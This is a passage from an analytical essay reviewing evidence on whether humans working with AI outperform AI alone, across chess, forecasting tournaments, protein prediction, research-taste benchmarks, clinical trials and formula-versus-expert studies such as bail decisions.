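The whole 32nd final had 136 games. Its players were all people using engines, so even 12,000 such games would only compare centaurs with each other.

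The same draws make the advantage less valuable. A side that wins 60% of decisive games leads by about 43 Elo points at ordinary chess's draw rate, 8 points at the Ultimate Challenge's, and less than one point at the correspondence final's. An advantage that small takes thousands of games to detect and is of little use to someone who plays 16 games in two years.

Engine tournaments avoid this problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. In one such 100-game championship match, Stockfish beat the neural-network engine Leela by 18 wins to 9, so more than a quarter of the games were decisive. A centaur could play a similar match against its own engine, on equal hardware and with each side playing every starting position as both White and Black. But imposing the openings would prevent centaurs from choosing their own, which seems to have given them most of their advantage in 2014.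 Announcing the starting positions well in advance, as Molina suggested for freestyle tournaments, would at least let people prepare for them.

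## What do contests outside chess show?

Forecasting tournaments can show small differences in skill that draws hide in chess, because every question adds to a score. Other contests score people and machines on the same scale at predicting protein shapes, solving programming problems and choosing experiments. Few of these include a mixed team, and even fewer compare that team with the machine alone.

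### Forecasters against bots

In the late 2010s, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition for mixed teams of people and machines. One entry, SAGE, showed volunteers forecasts from statistical models, then combined the volunteers' answers with the models' forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. Over eight months, 1,085 people answered 398 questions on subjects such as conflicts and disease outbreaks. SAGE was more accurate than a group of people who had no machine forecasts, which shows augmentation. The result did not establish synergy, because the main comparison was with people rather than with the models alone.

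Newer tournaments set language models, which can attempt almost any question, against people instead of teaming them up. The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with a team of professional forecasters. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. The professionals won easily in early 2025. They kept a clear lead in the next quarter, when, according to Metaculus, 54 bot-makers entered and ten professionals answered 96 of the 348 questions. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions. The professionals won again, but the gap had nearly closed, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

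Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for people. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the places of Metaculus's own bots:

| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among people who answered most questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

Among regular entrants, the bots finished around the middle or below it. They look exceptional in the middle column because most entrants answered few questions.

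People still do a lot of work on a bot before it forecasts anything. Their role resembles that of the people in engine chess tournaments. In a survey after the second tournament of 2025, successful bot-makers recommended averaging several forecasts for each question and reading the bot's reasoning on old questions to improve its instructions. Seven of the top ten bot-makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists.

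ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that models would close it in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably already closed it.

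The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it adjusts for difficulty to compare them with models' answers to different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the models had caught up with superforecasters' past performance, not with superforecasters competing today. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

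A second objection concerns what the score measures. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), points out that ForecastBench gave its forecasters the market price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 scored worse than the price on these questions. None beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median.

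A forecaster who is given the market price is like an officer who may override a formula. Repeating the price would have beaten most entrants, so most departures from it did more harm than good. These questions also can't cleanly separate human judgement from machine judgement, because the price already contains the judgement of many traders.

### Averaging people's forecasts with a model's

A fixed rule can combine the two forecasts without anyone having to decide when to depart from the price. For Brier scores, there is an exact formula for a half-and-half average:

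score of the average = mean of the two scores − ¼ × mean squared difference between the two forecasts

The average beats the better forecaster only if the mean squared difference between their forecasts is more than twice the gap between their scores. The gap in October 2025 was 0.020, so the mean squared difference would have to exceed 0.04, which means the forecasts would typically have to differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, any disagreement makes the average better than both. Combining them is therefore most useful when they are equally accurate, and a plain average is unlikely to beat a machine that is far more accurate than the person.

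Nobody can apply this test to the superforecasters of 2024 and the latest models on ForecastBench, because the two groups did not answer any of the same questions. Metaculus has records of professionals and bots answering the same questions, so it could calculate how the average of their forecasts would have scored.

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed two language models the median human forecast for each question. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. The models gave the human forecast too little weight or used it badly, much as people often do with a machine's advice. Combining the forecasts improved on the models alone, but synergy would also require beating the human median.

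*AIA Forecaster* (2025) comes closer to a test of synergy. It describes a system that searches the news, produces several forecasts and reconciles them. The system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it was less accurate than the market price on a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets. Combining its forecasts with the price gave a more accurate forecast than the price alone. If we count the price as a human forecast, which is roughly fair for 2025, the combination was more accurate than either the human or the machine forecast. Byun and Wilder found no such gain from adding GPT-5 to human forecasts on ForecastBench, but the people in their data were far less accurate than a heavily traded market.

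### Proteins and programs

CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Automatic servers have three days to submit predictions without human help. Expert groups have about three weeks and can use the servers' predictions, either by choosing one or correcting it, or start afresh.

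Even with these advantages, the experts' lead was small well before AlphaFold. In 2006, only two expert groups did better overall than the best server on proteins that had a known relative to use as a template. In 2020, Google DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold, a neural network, as an expert group. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how much of each protein is in the right place. On the assessors' overall ranking it scored 244.0, and the next group scored 90.8. DeepMind's staff intervened by hand on some proteins, but they later reported that an improved version did equally well without intervention.

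For complexes, in which several proteins fit together, most of the leading groups in the contest's 2024 round used AlphaFold and clearly beat its default output. They prepared the input data more carefully, modelled parts of long chains separately, generated very large numbers of candidate structures and chose among them. One group got more than 60% of the antibody complexes right with a method that did not rely mainly on AlphaFold.

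These groups beat the standard program, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from human judgement. Laboratories have automated much of this procedure, and some enter both an expert group and a server. All groups remained weak at choosing among their candidates. Those that generated the best candidates often ranked a worse one first, so better selection alone would have improved their results.

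Programming contests in 2025 compared people with machines but had no mixed entries. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, contestants had ten hours to write a program for a planning problem with no perfect solution. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and an OpenAI model came second, ahead of the other 11 finalists. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals in September, the best student team solved 11 of the 12 problems, and OpenAI's system solved all 12 in a parallel contest with the same time limit. Each student team had three people sharing one computer. In OpenAI's system, two models generated solutions and one of the models chose which to submit.

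### Choosing which experiment to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts at deciding which experiments are worth running, using eight machine-learning problems such as choosing data to train a language model. A "Researcher", either a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the "Coder", writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single processor, or after 120 hours in all.

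Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best attempt on each as the human standard. They measured how much computing time the experts and the AI models needed to reach the same score. If the expert uses 40 hours of computing time and the model uses 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

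The experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments, so no person and model shared that job. But every expert worked with an AI Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, so in another sense they were all in mixed teams. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both that job and the coding by itself, its multiplier was 0.80, so the expert with Opus 4.8 may have been slightly better than Opus 4.8 alone. The evidence is weak, because the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.80 and the human standard is the best of about three attempts. Opus 5.5, released soon after Opus 4.8, was a better choice than the expert for designing and interpreting experiments. When it replaced the expert and the Coder stayed the same, the two models together needed less than half the computing time.

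People might still have a useful role alongside Opus 5.5. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check, so it could mistake luck for progress. A person reviewing its conclusions might catch such mistakes, but nobody has yet tested whether the review would save more computing time than it uses.

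### When the standard is expert opinion

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that models did worse than people at what sounds like a similar skill. They had a model write proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and where the researchers felt strongly confident.

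The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs, while another researcher would do so in an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that when models cannot use a shortcut, their scores have been falling over time, most of all for OpenAI's models, which now score below chance. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy. A model that knew nothing would score about 50%, so a reliably lower score would mean the model responds to something the researchers care about but prefers the opposite.

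The original results contain a hint of this too. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question as asked.

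TasteVal scores a choice by the result of running the experiment, whereas TASTE scores it by whether experts agree with it, and nobody carried out TASTE's proposals to see which were better. Suppose the experts prefer the better proposal in 75% of pairs. A model that always picked the better one would then score only 75%, while a model that had learned to imitate the experts, including their mistakes, could score higher. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so TASTE's answers come from the minority of cases in which experts could agree.

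The two tests also measure different kinds of judgement. TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem and a measure of progress, whereas TASTE tests judgement of which research is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The gap between the TasteVal and TASTE results may therefore partly reflect a real weakness in choosing problems.

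*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a third standard. It gave models the research literature up to 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This standard does not rely on quick opinions, but it counts a good idea as a miss if nobody pursued it in 2026.

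### How soon the score arrives

The contests differ in how well they can measure success and how long people must wait for the result.

| Contest | What counts as success | When the score arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | The program passes tests or gets a high score | Within minutes |
| TasteVal | The result scores well on unseen data | Usually within ten minutes of an experiment ending |
| CASP | The prediction matches the measured shape | After months |
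| Forecasting | The event happens or doesn't | After days to months |
| TASTE | Experts prefer the same proposal | No outcome ever arrives |

Fast, reliable scores help machines because developers can train on them and because a model can try something during the contest, read the score and try again. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the measure of success on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts never attempted the problems with the measure hidden, so their performance might have fallen as much.

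A good archive of past answers can be as useful to a machine as quick feedback. Protein scores arrive slowly during a contest, but AlphaFold could learn from a large archive of protein shapes that laboratories had already measured. Forecasting also has an archive of past questions with known outcomes, but a model's training data may already include those outcomes, which makes it harder to test the model on them.

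People still appear to have their clearest lead in judging research proposals, where neither condition holds. The same lack of outcomes makes that lead hard to verify and would stop a mixed team from learning whom to trust. A research funder could learn more by funding a random selection of each side's choices when its experts and a model disagree, then comparing the results. The results might take several years, and by then the model would be long out of date.

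## Do people with AI advice decide better than the AI alone?

Few contests score both a human-machine team and the machine alone, but many laboratory experiments do. In most of these experiments, a person makes the decision with advice from a machine.

The best-known summary of these experiments is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions, so the meta-analysis covers 370 effects.

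The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, enough to put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. This is augmentation. The comparison with the better member, which tests for synergy, came out negative overall:

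| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effects, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and then the person chose between the two answers.

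Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone mattered even more. One study used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. At classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI helped people in both tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only when classifying birds.

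Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may also play a part, which is that people mostly keep to their own judgement and move some way towards the advice. The team then does somewhat better than the person alone, but that is enough for synergy only if the person was already better than the AI.

The comparison is slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured scores is partly luck. But with 50 people in each group, this bias would lower the result by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to explain the whole loss.

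### Has generative AI changed the result?

There was some reason to think the loss was shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues also hoped that generative AI would make synergy more common.

Their next meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does not support this. Its AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read the papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new papers appear. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

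The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because fewer than one in ten experiments also measured the AI alone. The rest could test only for augmentation. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the team checked only 30 by hand at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies, collected by different methods, show the same pattern.

Synergy was higher where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This newer result is more encouraging than the 2024 analysis, in which only three experiments set such a division in advance and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. However, studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to divide.

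Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute what the 2024 average means. They re-examined the 74 papers behind it and found that a typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. Average synergy was +0.12 in the ten studies that gave feedback and −0.17 in the others. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

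The idea is plausible, and it fits Althöfer's experience of having to test his chess programs intensively before he could use them well. But the evidence is thin, because neither of the two positive averages is clearly different from zero and no study in the collection compared people who were given feedback with people who weren't.

### Doctors with language models

Several randomised trials have tested language models as advisers to doctors. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only those sources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

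Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their own views, but the trial did not test these explanations. Results also vary with the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, and the doctors took about two minutes longer over each case.

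Changing how doctors and the model work together seems to help more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT assessed each case independently. The GPT then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the AI may therefore have done as well as the AI alone, but there is no sign that they did better.

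AI advice can make doctors much more accurate when the subject is unfamiliar. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Some of this improvement may come from seeing the same cases twice.

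Newer models score much higher than doctors working alone. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared them on 149 primary care cases. For choosing diagnostic tests, the best model scored 90 out of 100 and the physicians 67. For choosing the initial treatment, the scores were 87 and 61.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) tested in *First, do NOHARM* whether doctors could add something to an AI model. Their 100 cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Then 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They did better with access to AI, but still worse than the leading models alone.

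Many of the doctors hardly used GPT-5.4. Those who consulted it had an average of 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

This suggests that the doctors and the model noticed different things, but it is weaker evidence of possible synergy than it seems. "As they had used it" refers to GPT-5.4's answers to a few short questions, and a full request might have produced a better plan. The scoring also treated an action as missing if a plan only implied it, which favours the long, explicit plans that models, unlike busy doctors, tend to write.

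### Why good advice did not help radiologists

A team can underuse advice and still gain from it, but some teams gain nothing. To find out why, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists combined an AI's estimates with their own. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimated the probability of each disease. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

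The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI's estimates helped radiologists when it was confident that a disease was absent and hurt them when it was unsure. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly might learn nothing from an uncertain estimate, but should not do worse after seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a combination of two mistakes.

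One mistake is giving the AI too little weight. In the model that best fits the radiologists' answers, AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4. On its own, this mistake would waste much of the advice but would not make anyone's decisions worse.

The other is double-counting evidence that the AI and the radiologist both get from the X-ray, as in Amin and colleagues' model. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate is 30%. That is three times the usual rate, so it looks like confirmation, and with the weights from the study the radiologist would raise her estimate to about 50%. But the AI's estimate is probably based on the same shadow, and it is lower than hers, so she should stay at 40% or go down.

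The radiologists did make this kind of error. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their estimates, where a correct combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by what double-counting should do in each:

| Expected effect of double-counting | Share of cases | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
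| Moves it the right way, but perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three changes, weighted by how common the cases are, add up to almost exactly zero.

The radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and seen 50 examples of its output, so unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't explain the result. About half of them did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless the others can learn to combine the evidence properly, it is best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate.

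The benefit is similarly uncertain in other kinds of imaging. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. Clinicians found 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer, compared with 82% without AI, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

### Pooling opinions instead of giving advice

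A team can avoid these mistakes by combining opinions with a fixed rule. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave their five most probable diagnoses for every case.

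A program first matched different names for the same disease, using a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then got one point for being first on a list, half a point for being second, a third for being third, and so on. The program multiplied the points from each list by a weight based on its author's accuracy in a separate set of cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis.

Suppose a physician and two models have equal weight. The physician lists gout and then cellulitis, one model lists septic arthritis and then gout, and the other lists cellulitis and then gout. Gout gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points, cellulitis gets 1½ and septic arthritis gets 1. The group's answer is gout, although only the physician put it first.

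Combining one physician with one model gave better diagnoses than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding physicians to all five models together also improved the diagnoses. The five models combined had outperformed 85% of the physicians, so the physicians did not help by being better diagnosticians overall.

Physicians contributed by making different mistakes from the models. The right diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis, whereas two models often did. Because there are thousands of possible diseases, wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, while right answers add up on one. This can't happen with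 a yes-or-no question, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and physicians added least to the best of them, so they may add even less to current models. The platform also chose cases partly for their teaching value, which probably left out many simple ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic.

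Pooling has a more general advantage. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a form of it for tasks such as spotting skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, this method was more accurate on every dataset than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

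The gain came from the cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Second person gets it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong, while the second person had no answer to defend. On these figures, advised people were right in about 52% of the disagreements and the second person in about 62%. Following the AI every time would also have given the right answer in about 62%. Advised people therefore did worse than the AI alone. Pooling avoided that loss of accuracy but, on average, only roughly matched the AI. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and part of its lead over advice may come from that extra work.

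Teams of people and AI can still do better than either alone when a right answer is easy to recognise. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, while people alone got slightly more than a third right. A perfect selector choosing among the team's AI systems would have got about three quarters right. Someone who can't recall the name of a river may recognise it when she sees it, so a poor quiz player can be a good judge of answers. This kind of recognition doesn't help people judge a faint shadow on an X-ray.

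### Would it be different at work?

People in an experiment may not try as hard as they would with a real patient, but this seems to matter little for the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of them a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the effect of the AI. The participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Low effort is a more serious concern in studies of online workers, who, in the 2026 meta-analysis, benefited less from AI than other participants did.

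Experiments may also withhold information that people would have at work, such as a patient's clinical history. Having that history made the radiologists more accurate, but it did not make the AI's advice any more useful to them.

A third worry is that the AI's score is too high because its developers have tuned it to the test. Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases secret to check for this. When they trained two models on the published cases, both became nearly perfect on those but not on the secret ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed that pattern. However, every model did worse when the cases included irrelevant details. Written cases also overstate what the AI can do alone, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the findings.

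Field trials avoid most of these problems. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes during the consultation. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

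The AI clearly improved the records. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the AI. The reviewers also examined 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers evidently underused this advice, as people do in laboratory studies. They followed only 20% of these warnings fully and 57% partly, and the reviewers thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

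People also sometimes accept bad advice from an AI. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier period in 16 Kenyan clinics. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 consultations, a risk in the clinician's first notes did not appear in the final version. The tool seems to have removed more risks than it introduced, but these counts don't measure how serious each risk was.

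Both Kenyan studies compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, or with their own first drafts. These comparisons can test for augmentation in real conditions, but testing for synergy would require letting the AI decide alone for some patients, which neither study did.

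## Should people be able to overrule a formula?

Long before language models existed, psychologists were comparing experts with formulas that decide alone. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl described two ways to predict what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, often by adding up scores with different weights. Meehl found about 20 studies that tried both, and the experts were clearly better in at most one.

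*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared formulas with experts. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reported that formulas did better in 64 comparisons, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. Grove and Meehl attributed the experts' eight better results to chance and to experts having information that the formula lacked. A tie also favours the formula in practice, because it is cheaper to run.

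### Why simple formulas win

A formula has two advantages over an expert. It gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, and it can give each fact the weight that past outcomes justify. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolated the first advantage by building formulas that copied experts. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists and trainees had read the personality tests of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each judge, Goldberg found the weighted sum of test scores that best reproduced that judge's answers, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the formulas were more accurate than the judges they were based on.

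Robyn Dawes, who studied such formulas in the 1970s, set the result beside two other ways of choosing the weights:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.28 |
| Formula copied from the judge | 0.31 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.34 |
| Formula with weights fitted to true diagnoses | 0.46 |

A formula that copies a judge keeps the judge's mistaken weights but applies them consistently. Consistency helped only a little here, and better weights helped much more. But when students predicted other students' grades, using formulas that copied them raised the correlation with the actual grades from 0.33 to 0.50, so inconsistency can reduce accuracy considerably.

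A copy also leaves out anything the judge noticed that was not in the test scores. If those observations had been worth much, the copies would have done worse than the judges.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it contained none. For the baker who wants a loan, the equivalent might be a contract she signed yesterday to supply a supermarket.

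The argument works only if the person can tell broken legs from ordinary cases. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and in 20 of them a rare fact makes its answer wrong. In the other 980, it is right 80% of the time. A person who can overrule the formula recognises 18 of the 20 exceptions, which adds 18 correct decisions. But she also mistakes some ordinary cases for exceptions. Each time she changes the answer in one of these, she has an 80% chance of making a correct answer wrong and a 20% chance of fixing a wrong one, so she loses 0.6 of a correct decision on average.

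| Ordinary cases she takes for exceptions | Answers she changes | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | +12 |
| 3% | 47 | 0 |
| 10% | 116 | −41 |

Although she catches nine exceptions in ten, she does harm overall if she misjudges more than about 3% of the ordinary cases. Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust wrote in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

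### What happened when judges overruled

This is difficult to check in real decisions because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a US judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he comes back for his hearing and whether the police arrest him again, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. If she overruled a formula that recommended release, the records don't show whether she prevented a crime or jailed somebody harmless. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Employers have it too, since they never see how rejected applicants would have worked.

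In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. A formula scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judge could overrule the recommendation for any reason. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations (12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain).

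Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. A lenient judge and a strict one are hard to compare, so they compared each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had been kept in jail, so the team couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everybody with a low score. The team could therefore extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% and estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

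Overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

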